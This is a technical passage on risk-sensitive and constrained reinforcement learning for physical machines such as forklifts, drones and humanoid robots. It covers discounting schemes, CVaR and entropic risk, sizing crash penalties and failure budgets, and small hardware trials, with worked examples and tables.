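The known length T matters because the one-step factor approaches 1, so later updates hardly shrink errors. Plain hyperbolic weights also have an infinite sum, so a machine earning 1 per step forever has an infinite return. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the value is finite with the discount (1 + kt)^(−b) if b is above 1 and rewards have an upper limit. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the one-step factor at a value below 1, which makes the discount hyperbolic at first and exponential later. Once it is exponential, their bound on the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy applies.

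The policy depends on the time elapsed since the run began. The discount can stay at 1 for a whole eight-hour shift and then drop to nearly 0, which would suit a machine whose accidents matter equally all day. However, the planning horizon shrinks from eight hours as the shift goes on, so a controller one minute from the end plans only one minute ahead.

### Six plans from one grid

Moghimi and colleagues illustrate the framework with the grid of six targets from the first section. The exponential agent has γ = 0.8 and the hyperbolic agent has k = 1. Each combination of discount and risk attitude leads to a different target:

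| Objective | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Second | First |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | Third | Fifth |
| Entropic risk, β = 1.5 | Fourth | Sixth |

In the first row, the agent chooses between a target that gives its reward at step 1 and one that gives a mean reward of 35 at step 3. The two extra steps multiply a reward's weight by 0.64 under the exponential discount (γ = 0.8) and by 0.5 under the hyperbolic discount (k = 1). The second target is therefore worth as much as a mean reward of 22.4 at step 1 to the exponential agent and 17.5 to the hyperbolic agent. The first target's mean reward lies between these figures, so only the hyperbolic agent chooses it.

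The calculation below gives the entropic risk for the second row at β = 0.5. When a target has two possible rewards, they are equally likely.

| Target | Step | Reward | Value, γ = 0.8 | Value, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 | 70 or 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Third | 5 | 40 or 10 | 4.65 | 2.90 |
| Fourth | 7 | 20 | 4.19 | 2.50 |
| Fifth | 9 | 70 or 20 | 4.00 | 3.23 |

The fifth target has better outcomes than the third but comes four steps later. At γ = 0.8, those steps multiply its weight by 0.41, which is enough to outweigh its better outcomes. With k = 1, they multiply it by 0.6, and the fifth target still ranks above the third.

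The hyperbolic one-step factors are 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, 0.8, 0.83 and so on. A hyperbolic agent is therefore more impatient than one with γ = 0.8 for the first three steps and more patient after the fourth. The risk-neutral agent's closest choice is between early targets, where hyperbolic discounting makes it more impatient, so its choice moves earlier. The risk-averse agents reject the early gambles and choose among later targets, where hyperbolic discounting makes them more patient.

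This pattern depends on the parameters. With k = 0.01, every one-step factor is above 0.99, so replacing γ = 0.99 with this discount can only move such choices later.

With 10% CVaR, the hyperbolic agent is indifferent between the fourth and sixth targets because each target's worst outcome is worth 2.5. Moghimi and colleagues warn that such ties give a learner no signal to distinguish the actions.

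### Mixing several discount factors

For larger problems, Moghimi and colleagues use a mixture of m exponential discounts, as Fedus and colleagues do, but let its weights change with time:

w_{i,t} = w_i γ_iᵗ / Σ_j w_j γ_jᵗ

In an equal mixture of γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, each discount factor has half the weight at step 0. By step 50, γ = 0.99 has 99% of the weight, so the agent has become more patient. The stationary method would keep the weights equal throughout. In the grid example, a mixture of 3 discount factors gave the right hyperbolic plan for one of the three risk attitudes, a mixture of 6 for two, and a mixture of 10 for all three.

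The network predicts a separate return distribution for each discount factor, with one shared stock as input. The agent combines these distributions by adding quantiles at the same level. This gives the correct mean, but it gives the correct distribution only if the runs that are bad under one discount factor are also bad under the others. Suppose half of all runs earn 10 immediately and the other half earn 20 after 50 steps. Under the equal mixture at step 0, the true returns are 10 and 6.1. Adding quantiles gives 11.05 and 5.05, which overstates the spread. A risk-averse controller that uses the mixture could therefore misestimate the tail of its return distribution, so a designer should check the combined distribution against sampled returns.

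### The experiments

In the wealth-management experiment, an agent starts with 100 and chooses among 15 investment portfolios. It can buy an early goal for 100 halfway through and a late goal for 150 at the end. Moghimi and colleagues trained each agent three times and evaluated each policy over 10,000 simulated episodes. The table gives the results for a risk-neutral agent when the late goal is worth twice as much as the early one.

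| Discount | Early goal, 10 periods | Late goal, 10 periods | Early goal, 30 periods | Late goal, 30 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 77% | 23% | 74% |
| γ = 0.99 | 26% | 74% | 28% | 70% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 28% | 74% | 44% | 59% |

Over 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent chose the early goal much more often. Moghimi and colleagues conclude that an exponential discount fails to capture this preference, but the comparison partly reflects different amounts of impatience. Only two dates carry rewards, and waiting from period 15 to period 30 multiplies the hyperbolic weight by 0.70. A constant γ of about 0.977 gives the same ratio, so a risk-neutral agent would have the same best policy under either discount. For the 10-period problem, the matching γ is about 0.964, so no single γ can reproduce both results.

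The discount made little difference to agents that maximised 10% CVaR. In the same 30-period problem, they bought the early goal in 89% of episodes without a discount and in 84% with the hyperbolic one, with standard errors of six to eight percentage points. Strong risk aversion led both agents to secure a goal as soon as they could.

The largest test used 50 Atari games, with three training runs for each agent on each game. All agents were risk-neutral, and each trained for 10 million steps. The agent with changing weights used ten discount factors and k = 0.05.

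| Compared with | Games in which it scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary hyperbolic agent | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Stationary hyperbolic agent that also sees the clock | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Agent that learns all ten discount factors and acts on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17% |
| Exponential agent, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51% |

The second row is the fairest test of the changing weights, because both agents have the same information. Access to the clock may account for much of the improvement in the other rows. The scores were also undiscounted, so an agent whose horizon lengthens during a game may have an advantage whether or not hyperbolic preferences are useful in themselves. With three runs per game, the results for individual games are uncertain, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent.

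Moghimi and colleagues did not test a physical system. Their closest test was a simulated moon landing with wind, in which their method earned more reward than the stationary one. Their algorithms also handle only discrete actions, so they cannot directly set a steering angle or a motor torque. The evidence supports making a controller's policy depend on elapsed time whenever the discount is not exponential, but it does not show that hyperbolic discounting makes a machine safer.

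### Total reward without a discount

If a task is certain to end, the controller can maximise the entropic risk of the plain sum of rewards. Let W(s) be the lowest achievable value of E[exp(−βG)] from state s, where G is the undiscounted sum. Then W is 1 once the task has ended, and otherwise

W(s) = min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−βr) W(s′)

The coefficient β stays the same at every step, so risk aversion does not weaken over time. Su and colleagues prove that a single policy based only on the current state is optimal, even with both positive and negative rewards. The result extends to EVaR, which requires an additional search over β. CVaR still requires a policy that depends on past rewards. Marthe and colleagues note that a policy optimal for entropic risk can also be optimal for every later part of the task, which is not true of most risk measures.

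For example, suppose each step of a delivery costs 1. A forklift on the busy route has a 20% chance of finishing at each step, so it takes 5 steps on average, while the quiet route always takes 6. A risk-neutral forklift takes the busy route. For a forklift with β = 0.1, the equation for the busy route is W = e^0.1 × (0.8W + 0.2), which gives W = 1.91 and a risk-adjusted cost of 10 × log 1.91 ≈ 6.5. The quiet route's cost is still 6 because its length is certain, so this forklift takes the quiet route, and it would make the same choice in the same situation at any later time.

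The theorem has two conditions. First, the task must eventually end under every policy that uses only the current state. This condition fails if a forklift can wait in a safe corner forever, so the designer must add a time limit or a chance of ending. Second, the best achievable value must be finite. The busy route on its own has a finite value only for β below about 0.22. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) applies the same objective to games.

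### The long-run tail of a single period

A machine that runs indefinitely has no total to maximise. Average-reward methods instead look at its behaviour in steady state, once the influence of the starting state has faded. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost in a single period of steady operation. They state CVaR for costs, so lower is better, and their level of 0.9 corresponds to the worst 10%. After each period with cost C, their algorithm makes three updates:

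1. It raises its estimate v of the 90% cost quantile by nine units if C is above v, and otherwise lowers it by one unit. The unit shrinks over time, and the movements balance when 10% of costs are above v.
2. It replaces the cost with v + max(C − v, 0)/0.1, whose long-run average is the CVaR if v is correct. It then updates the value of the action taken, measured relative to a reference state.
3. It moves the policy slightly towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost, while still trying every action occasionally.

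The third update has to be slow because the quantile depends on the policy. The proofs require continuously distributed costs and a process in which the influence of the starting state fades at a uniform rate. They also require a reference state that the machine occupies more than half the time under every policy, which few real machines have. Even then, the proofs guarantee only that the policy reaches a local optimum, and only if learning brings it close enough to one.

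Wang and colleagues compare their conditions with those of two earlier methods. A 2023 method by Xia and colleagues can find the global optimum but needs a known model. RED, which Rojas and Lee published in 2025, learns from experience and converges to the optimal CVaR. It requires bounded rewards and balanced updates across all states and actions, and that balance is hard to maintain while exploring less over time.

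In a simulated machine-replacement problem, the new method ended with the best policy in all 30 runs, and RED did so in 28 or 29, depending on the cost distribution. This comparison is weak because both methods started with the best policy. In another test with three different starting points, both methods reached the best policy every time.

The other example is a battery with six storage levels. In each period, the controller charges or discharges the battery before renewable supply and customer demand are known. The best of the 216 possible policies cycles through levels of 0.4, 1.6 and 1.0, with a CVaR of 18.41 and a mean cost of 7.92. The method found a policy with this CVaR in all 30 runs when it started with at least 5,000 random steps, and in 29 of 30 when it started with 2,000.

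The storage example falls outside the theory because its costs are discrete and the best policy is periodic. It also shows little about the value of risk aversion, because the same policy minimises the mean cost. But it does show that the CVaR depends on how the tail is defined. For the same policy, pooling the costs from all three positions in the cycle gives the figure of 18.41, while calculating the CVaR at each position and then averaging gives 13.66.

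### Can a per-step measure express the risk of a whole run?

Moghimi and colleagues reject average-reward methods for their purposes because, they argue, a utility function for the total return is incompatible with an objective based on per-step averages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion, like any based on a per-step distribution, cannot distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them.

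For example, suppose two machines work shifts of 100 steps. The first has an independent 5% chance of losing 1 at each step. The second loses nothing in 95% of shifts and loses 1 at every step in the other 5%.

| Measure of loss | Scattered faults | Clustered faults |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per shift | 5 | 5 |
| 10% CVaR of a single step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% CVaR of a whole shift | 9.1 | 50 |
| Entropic risk per shift, β = 0.05 | 5.1 | 42.5 |

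The last row shows that the objection does not apply to every long-run average. Its calculation adds up the losses over many shifts, applies entropic risk to the total, and then divides by the number of shifts. It detects the clusters because it applies the risk measure after adding up the losses rather than before.

A designer can also make a per-step method account for whole shifts by storing the accumulated loss in the state and assigning all of it to the last step. The worst 10% of shifts then correspond to the worst 0.1% of steps, and CVaR at that level gives the correct values, 9.1 and 50. But the state must now track the time within the shift, which makes the process periodic and violates the conditions of Wang and colleagues. The learner would also have to estimate a much more extreme quantile.

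## Writing safety limits when costs are discounted

Discounting weakens a safety limit because an accident counts for less the later it happens. A designer can write the limit as a crash penalty inside the reward, or as a constraint that keeps safety costs separate and gives them a budget. In both cases, the designer has to set the penalty or budget to account for the delay between a bad action and the damage.

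### Sizing a crash penalty

Suppose an action earns an extra reward g at once, but with probability p it makes a crash unavoidable k steps later. With a crash penalty of C, the action costs pγᵏC on average, so a risk-neutral controller avoids it only if

C > g/(pγᵏ)

If the crash also ends the run, the reward the machine misses as a result counts towards C. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for g = 2 and p = 1%.

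| Delay k | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 574 | 221 | 202 |
| 100 | 7.5 million | 546 | 221 |
| 300 | about 10¹⁶ | 4,078 | 270 |

A penalty that suits a crash after one delay is wrong for a crash after another. At γ = 0.99, a controller with a penalty of 4,078 would give up a reward of 41 to avoid a 1% chance of an immediate crash, although the designer thought avoiding that risk was worth only 2. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) warn in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that large safety weights can produce a controller that is safe only because it does not do its job.

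Sometimes the designer can remove the delay by applying the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan et al., 2021) uses the example of a car that can brake at up to 5 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop, so it will hit any obstacle closer than that. If it starts braking fully just after passing the 40 m point, it collides almost 4 seconds later. At 10 Hz and γ = 0.9, discounting reduces the collision penalty to 1.5% of its full weight. A penalty for entering the region where the car can no longer stop in time keeps its full weight, but the designer must know where that region begins.

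### Setting a limit instead of a price

With a constraint, the designer states how much risk is acceptable and the training algorithm finds the penalty. After each round, the algorithm raises the penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, if the safety cost exceeds the limit, and lowers it otherwise. Paternain and colleagues prove that the best multiplier gives the same optimal reward as the constraint. The proof assumes bounded rewards, policies that can take any form, including random ones, and at least one policy that keeps the cost strictly below the limit. In principle, then, a well-chosen penalty can achieve whatever a constraint can, but with a constraint the designer doesn't have to guess the weight, which changes whenever the reward does.

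However, the multiplier may never settle. Suppose the forklift cornering example from the first section keeps γ = 0.9 but drops the −100 from the reward, so that a tipped load simply ends the run. Full speed has a mean return of 8.55 and tips the load in 5% of runs, while low speed returns 4.05 and never tips it. If the limit is 2%, the best policy drives at full speed in a randomly chosen 40% of runs. No penalty makes a deterministic controller do this, because it always drives fast when the penalty is below 100 and slowly when it is above 100. At exactly 100, the two speeds tie. A learner that keeps adjusting the multiplier can swing between breaking the limit and being needlessly slow. Ma and colleagues describe such oscillation as a serious problem for these methods in general.

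### Turning a violation rate into a budget

Engineers often think in rates, such as "no more than 10% of actions may be dangerous", whereas the algorithm needs a budget for the discounted cost. Ma and colleagues convert one into the other by giving every dangerous action a cost of 1 and assuming that such actions are spread evenly over a run of N steps:

budget = rate × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

For a long run, the budget is roughly the rate times the effective horizon, so a rate of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 gives a budget of 10. This approximation is accurate only when the run is much longer than the horizon. For the same rate at γ = 0.999 and N = 1,000, the full formula gives 63 but the approximation gives 100, which would allow a rate of almost 0.16.

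The budget also depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous steps are evenly spaced. At γ = 0.99, a controller that acts safely for 230 steps and dangerously for the remaining 770 stays within the budget of 10, while one that acts dangerously only in the first 11 steps exceeds it.

Averaging across runs hides further violations. Ma and colleagues tested a standard Lagrangian method on a simulated car that collects bonuses among obstacles. Its rate of dangerous actions averaged 9.8% at the end of training, just within the 10% limit, yet 47 of 100 test runs exceeded that limit. Their own method learns a separate multiplier for every state, so that the limit applies from each starting point and not just on average. It cut the number of runs over the limit to 8, but the mean return fell from 11.0 to 7.5.

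If no policy can meet the limit from some state, as when the car is already too close to brake in time, the multiplier for that state grows without bound. A very large learned multiplier can therefore be a sign of such a state. In practice, a neural network estimates the multipliers and a hand-set threshold determines which ones count as infinite, so this test is only a heuristic. Even with exact learning, the limit would apply to the mean discounted cost from each state, not to every run.

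### What a discounted failure limit bounds

For failures that can happen only once, such as a fall, the natural cost is 1 on entering the failed state and 0 at all other times. A failure at step τ then has a discounted cost of γ^τ, which under the survival reading of γ is the chance that the run lasts that long. The mean discounted cost is therefore an average of failure probabilities over random horizons:

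E[Σ γᵗcₜ] = (1−γ) Σ γʰ P(failure by step h)

Wagener and colleagues use this identity to turn a limit on an average of failure probabilities into an ordinary cost constraint. The average gives most of its weight to short horizons, so a 1% limit can allow a high probability of failure over long ones. At γ = 0.99, half the weight is on horizons of 68 steps or fewer, and only 0.004% is on horizons of 1,000 steps or more. A machine that is certain to fail at step 459 meets the limit. So does a machine with a constant 0.01% chance of failure per step, even though at 10 Hz it has a 97% chance of failing within an hour.

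### Correcting the limit for a fixed run

An engineer more often wants the machine to stay safe from step 0 to step T with probability at least 1−δ. Without discounting, keeping the mean number of unsafe steps at or below δ is enough, because the chance of at least one unsafe step never exceeds that mean. The standard formulation gives each step an allowance of δ/(T+1). Adding a discount makes late unsafe steps count for less, which weakens the guarantee.

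Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated by how much. The guaranteed probability of safety falls from 1−δ to 1−δ−ε, where

ε = δ(κ − 1) ≤ δT(1−γ)/(2γᵀ)

and κ is the average of γ⁻ᵗ over steps 0 to T. For a fixed T, the error shrinks in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1. The factor γᵀ in the denominator matters just as much in practice, because it makes the error enormous when the run is much longer than the effective horizon. The table uses δ = 1% and T = 500, which is 10 seconds at 50 Hz.

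| γ | Failure chance the discounted limit allows | Corrected limit on discounted unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | up to 30% | 0.00007 |
| 0.999 | up to 1.30% | 0.0061 |
| 0.9999 | up to 1.03% | 0.0095 |

To restore the full guarantee, Mestres and colleagues replace the per-step allowance of δ/(T+1) with

δγᵀ(1−γ)/(1−γᵀ⁺¹)

The discounted sum of this over the run is δγᵀ. The limit is therefore the acceptable failure probability, δ, multiplied by γᵀ, the discount weight of the last step that matters. Paternain and colleagues had already derived the same total for runs without a fixed end, where the guarantee holds only up to a chosen step T. Their proof that some policy can meet the limit assumes that there is a policy whose chance of ever failing is at most δγᵀ(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and T = 500, that chance is less than one in a million.

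The corrected limit is safe but often stricter than necessary, because a run that stays unsafe for 50 steps counts 50 times. Counting only the first unsafe step in each run avoids this, and the same threshold of δγᵀ is still sufficient.

Mestres and colleagues also extended a training method that tries to keep every intermediate policy safe. Each update makes the parameter change closest to the one that would raise the reward fastest, subject to a condition that stops the safety cost from rising past its limit. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability later ones exceed the limit by no more than an amount that depends on bias and sampling error. The number of runs needed for this guarantee grows with the number of network parameters. By their formula, a network with 100,000 parameters would need about 440 million runs per update, assuming gradient samples no larger than 1 in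 each component, an error of 0.1 and a 0.01% chance of failure per update.

A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid was trained to walk, squat and crawl within limits on posture. When squatting, for instance, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground. Over five training runs per task, the method broke the limits far less often than PPO, a standard algorithm, trained on the same reward. On the squatting task, it was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and performed about as well. Adding a penalty to PPO's reward worked equally well on that task when the penalty had the right weight, but the right weight depended strongly on the task.

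The second machine was a Crazyflie drone that had to reach changing targets while some obstacles flew towards it. PPO's reward already included safety penalties, and increasing them made its training unstable. The new method kept violations low throughout training. Policies for both robots transferred to the real machines without further training, and the real drone avoided two approaching obstacles.

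These trials support the training method more than the theorem. Directly constraining the probability of staying safe tended to stall learning, perhaps because it rarely gave feedback. The experiments instead used a discounted cost that also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. Training also used fewer runs than the guarantee requires, step sizes outside the proven range, and biased estimates with no known tight bound on their error.

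### A separate discount factor for safety costs

Rewards and safety costs can have different discount factors. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, discount the reward but define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state. If failure incurs a cost of 1, this probability equals the expected total cost with a discount factor of 1. Their example is a chemical plant whose return measures its yield, and they consider it inappropriate for the return to also reflect an explosion that could kill people.

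Their method learns two values for each action, its return Q and its risk, and picks the action with the highest ξQ minus risk. It begins with ξ = 0, which finds the safest policy and shows whether the limit is achievable. It then raises ξ until the risk in some state of interest exceeds the limit, and keeps the last policy that met it.

They tested this on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, where the agent slips in a wrong direction 21% of the time. One goal is next to the error states and the other is far from them. With γ = 0.9 for the reward, a controller that ignores risk heads for the nearer goal, and its risk exceeds the 13% limit from two of the squares. The constrained controller met the limit from every square outside the error states. Risk measures on the return would not have helped, because every policy has the same worst case, and heading straight for the error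 states gives no more variance than heading straight for a goal.

Geibel and Wysotzki also applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller must keep the outflow close to a target, while the level and the concentrations stay within bounds with a set probability. Rewards depend only on the chosen outflow, but the risk depends on how full the tank is. If the controller's only input is the time, it cannot detect that keeping the outlet closed has raised the risk of an overflow. A designer who adds a safety cost should therefore check that the state includes the variables needed to predict that cost, even if the old state was enough to predict the reward.

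Separate discount factors make the best plan depend on time. With γ = 0.99 for rewards and 1 for risk, a gain of 10 at step 300 is worth 0.49 at the start, while a 1% risk at that step still counts as 1%. The plan therefore becomes more cautious as the run goes on, whereas with discounted entropic risk it becomes less cautious. A policy that depends only on the physical state can't follow such a plan, and learning may oscillate. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with one discount factor for both but using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. On the grid, this led to the same policy.

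An undiscounted cost also works only if runs end. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the designer can base the cost's discount factor on the longest delay between a bad action and the damage, and keep a shorter horizon for the reward, which is easier to learn. Many implementations allow separate discount factors but use the same value for both. Ma and colleagues, for example, write separate discount factors in their equations and set both to 0.99.

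### Limiting the tail of the cost

A policy can meet a limit on mean cost even if a few runs have very high costs. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, instead limit the CVaR of the discounted cost, which here is the average of the highest-cost fraction α of outcomes. A safety critic, separate from the network that predicts the reward, learns the distribution of future cost. The actor then maximises the return minus a weight times this CVaR, and training adjusts the weight to keep the CVaR within its limit.

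An earlier version of the critic learned only the mean and variance and assumed a normal distribution. The CVaR is then

mean + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) × standard deviation

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The newer version uses an implicit quantile network and averages its outputs at levels drawn between 1−α and 1. Suppose a load tips in 5% of runs at a discounted cost of 90, and other runs cost nothing.

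| α | True CVaR of cost | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 20 |
| 10% | 45 | 39 |
| 5% | 90 | 45 |

The approximation overestimates the cost at mild risk levels and underestimates it at strict ones. With a budget of 40 and α = 10%, the normal critic would accept this policy, but an accurate quantile critic would reject it.

In a simulated navigation task with hazards, Yang and colleagues found that both critics led to safer behaviour at α = 50% than limiting only the mean cost did. The quantile critic at 50% was the safest of the methods compared. That level averages across half of all outcomes, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the critic handles a 1% tail, where estimates are much less reliable.

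When costs are not discounted and a failure can happen only once, at a cost of 1, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a stricter limit on the mean. If the failure probability p is below α, the CVaR is p/α, so a budget d below 1 requires p ≤ αd. The safety critic is worth using when costs vary in size or recur.

As with the worn seal, no choice of α undoes the discount. At γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 500 steps has a discounted cost of only 0.0066. Yang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reapplying the limit at every step. Ten steps before the crash, its discounted cost has risen to 0.90, and the controller will act if it still can. This works for hazards the machine can still avoid once they come within the effective horizon, but not when an earlier action has already made the crash unavoidable.

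### Discounted values for reaching safety

Another approach learns which states the machine can be kept safe from. In a method that Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, each state has a margin l(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative on failure. The discounted reachability value satisfies

V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

As γ approaches 1, the safety value becomes the smallest future margin under the best policy, so a value of at least 0 means the machine can stay safe forever. With γ below 1, the value gives extra weight to the present margin and can be too optimistic. If the margin is 1 now and will unavoidably drop to −1 in k steps, the value is 1 − 2γᵏ. For k = 10, this is −0.81 at γ = 0.99 but +0.30 at γ = 0.9, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. The same error occurs at γ = 0.99 when k = 100.

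Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that learning values of this type for reaching a target safely has required a warm start and gradual increases in the discount factor, and that the results depend on how the designer scales the margin. They instead use a safe-arrival value, which is based on reaching a small region where a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The value is γᴺ if a policy reaches this region in N steps without failing on the way, and 0 otherwise.

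In a deterministic system, the safe states are exactly those with a positive optimal value, whatever the discount factor. Discounting lowers the value of a slow recovery but keeps it positive. It also makes the optimal policy move one step closer to safety at each time step. Without discounting, a controller could postpone recovery forever and still appear optimal at every step.

This property depends on exact values. At γ = 0.99, a rescue that takes 500 steps has a value of 0.0066, which a network with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish from 0. In a random environment, a positive value shows only that safe arrival is possible, and discounting can favour the riskier route. A route that arrives in 10 steps but crashes 10% of the time has a value of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for one that always arrives in 30 steps.

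Yun and colleagues therefore use the learned value to train a backup policy but do not rely on that value for their guarantee. Before each action, a projection layer simulates the backup policy forward in a known model of the machine. If the proposed action would prevent the backup policy from bringing the machine back safely, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that still allows a safe return. A badly trained backup policy makes the controller more restrictive but not less safe.

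Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a vertical loop extending above a 3 m ceiling. All 10,000 test runs, across ten trained controllers, stayed below the ceiling, compared with 70% for one constrained method, 59% for a Lagrangian method and 99.9% for a large penalty. Replacing a hand-designed backup with the learned one cut the position error from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. When they removed the projection layer after training, no run was safe, so the deployed machine needs the layer too. The guarantee depends on an exact, deterministic model, frequent enough checks and a starting state that the backup can handle.

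### Violations as chances of termination

A simpler method treats a violation as a chance that the run ends. If a violating step has a termination probability q, the learner multiplies all later rewards by 1−q, while the simulated machine can keep running. Legged-robot researchers have used this method with termination probabilities that increase with the size of the violation. The method works with ordinary algorithms because it changes only the effective discount, from γ to γ(1−q).

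If a violation ends the run with probability q, it lowers the expected return by q times the value of the rest of the run. For a machine that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of termination lowers the expected return by about 5. Ten steps before the end of a shift, the reduction is less than 0.5, which does little to deter violations. If future rewards are negative, termination raises the return, so training favors violations. The method therefore needs positive rewards, and it does not guarantee any particular violation rate. The probability q acts as a penalty weight, and the penalty for a violation k steps after its cause is still discounted by γᵏ.

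Wagener and colleagues use termination to train a policy with a provable limit on its discounted failure chance. During training, their method compares the discounted failure chance of a proposed action with that of a backup policy's action. If the proposed action's chance is higher by more than a threshold, the backup takes over, and the learner treats the run as having ended with a reward of −1. They prove that the final policy, running without the backup, has a discounted failure chance at most ε above the backup's, where ε is how far the learner's return falls short of the best possible return in this modified problem.

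With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so limiting the extra failure chance to 1% requires training to within 0.01 of the optimum. Few neural-network learners can be shown to get this close. The method may also lower the return by up to 2/(1−γ) times the probability that the best policy would have triggered a takeover. If that probability is 5%, the return could fall by as much as 10.

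### Maximising survival without a discount

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object to limits on mean cumulative cost in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* because such limits spread the danger of one moment over a whole run, even though a car can crash in a single step. They drop discounting and maximise the long-run survival rate. If Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between safe states, the chance of remaining safe for n steps shrinks roughly in proportion to Λⁿ. At Λ = 0.9999, that chance falls by about 63% every 10,000 steps.

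An emergency controller maximises the survival rate Λ against the worst choices of a regular controller, which minimises average running cost on the assumption that the machine stays safe. The proof of convergence covers finite problems in which the machine can reach any safe state from any other without leaving the safe set. A late failure reduces Λ as much as an early one, so this objective suits a machine that runs indefinitely. It is less informative about a short mission, because two controllers with the same Λ can differ in their chance of surviving the first few minutes. The designer also cannot specify an acceptable level of survival, because the method always maximises it.

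### A limit for a whole shift

Suppose a site accepts at most one tipped load per 10,000 hours, or a 0.08% chance per eight-hour shift. The forklift runs at 10 Hz with a time constant of 29 seconds, so γ = 0.9966. Multiplying 0.08% by the discount weight of the shift's last step gives a limit of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which no training algorithm can use.

The team can instead divide the shift into short manoeuvres. If loads tip only at corners, and a shift includes 200 corners lasting 10 seconds each, the failure chance per corner can be 4 in a million. The weight at the end of a corner is 0.71, so the corrected limit is 2.8 in a million. Hazards that carry over from one corner to the next, such as a worn seal, need their own limits.

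The limit is now a usable number, but it is far too small to learn from experience. Showing with 95% confidence that loads tip on no more than 4 in a million corners takes about 750,000 corners without a tipped load, or 30,000 hours of driving. A learned constraint can make tipping rare, but to guarantee a limit this strict, the team needs something it can verify without waiting for failures, such as a speed limiter based on the load's height and weight.

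## Judging the evidence from simulated and real machines

Published trials of distributional controllers on physical tasks are much too small to show that a controller meets a limit as strict as the forklift's. In the two hardware trials below with full published counts, each controller had 15 runs. Fifteen runs can show a large change in a machine's behaviour and the trade-offs that come with it, but they can't measure a low failure rate.

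### Fewer collisions, slower flights

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) trained a 27.5-gram quadcopter to reach a goal among obstacles that it could detect only with four laser beams. Every 0.1 seconds, an implicit quantile network selected the velocity whose return had the highest CVaR at level α. The reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −25 for a collision and −0.1 for an ordinary step, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. The baseline was DQN, a standard algorithm that predicts only mean returns. The table gives the results for 100 simulated layouts with 12 obstacles and a time limit of 20 seconds.

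| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Mean flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 56% | 39% | 5% | 8.3 s |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive α | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 more than halved the collisions, but nearly a quarter of the flights ran out of time, so only slightly more reached the goal. With only two obstacles, the same change reduced collisions from 12% to 9% and added just 0.3 seconds to the flight time. The adaptive controller lowers α when the lower half of the predicted return distribution widens and raises it when the distribution narrows. It performed best overall but still ran out of time in 15% of flights.

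The real drone made 45 flights in three rooms, 15 with each of three controllers. With α = 1, it collided in 5 of 15 flights, including all three flights in the most cluttered room. With α = 0.1 and with the adaptive controller, it never collided. If all flights were independent and α made no difference, a difference as large as 5 collisions to 0 would occur about 4% of the time. Even so, 15 flights without a collision rule out only collision rates above 18%, at 95% confidence.

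In the two rooms where the risk-neutral drone sometimes reached the goal, flights with α = 0.1 took 42% and 33% longer than risk-neutral flights, and adaptive flights took 22% and 7% longer. In a separate test with a U-shaped obstacle, the drone got stuck in the corner with every controller. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and a laptop ran the policy, so the trial did not test navigation with onboard equipment alone.

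Caution can make a controller take much longer. *DiffCVaR* (2026) adds a CVaR-based safety constraint to a learned controller but does not use distributional learning. In tests with 30 obstacles, collisions fell from 57.6% of runs to 7.8%, but the average trajectory took nearly three times as long. Such averages can exaggerate the delay if they include only successful runs, because a safer controller also completes harder layouts, which take longer.

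### Robots that stop instead of falling

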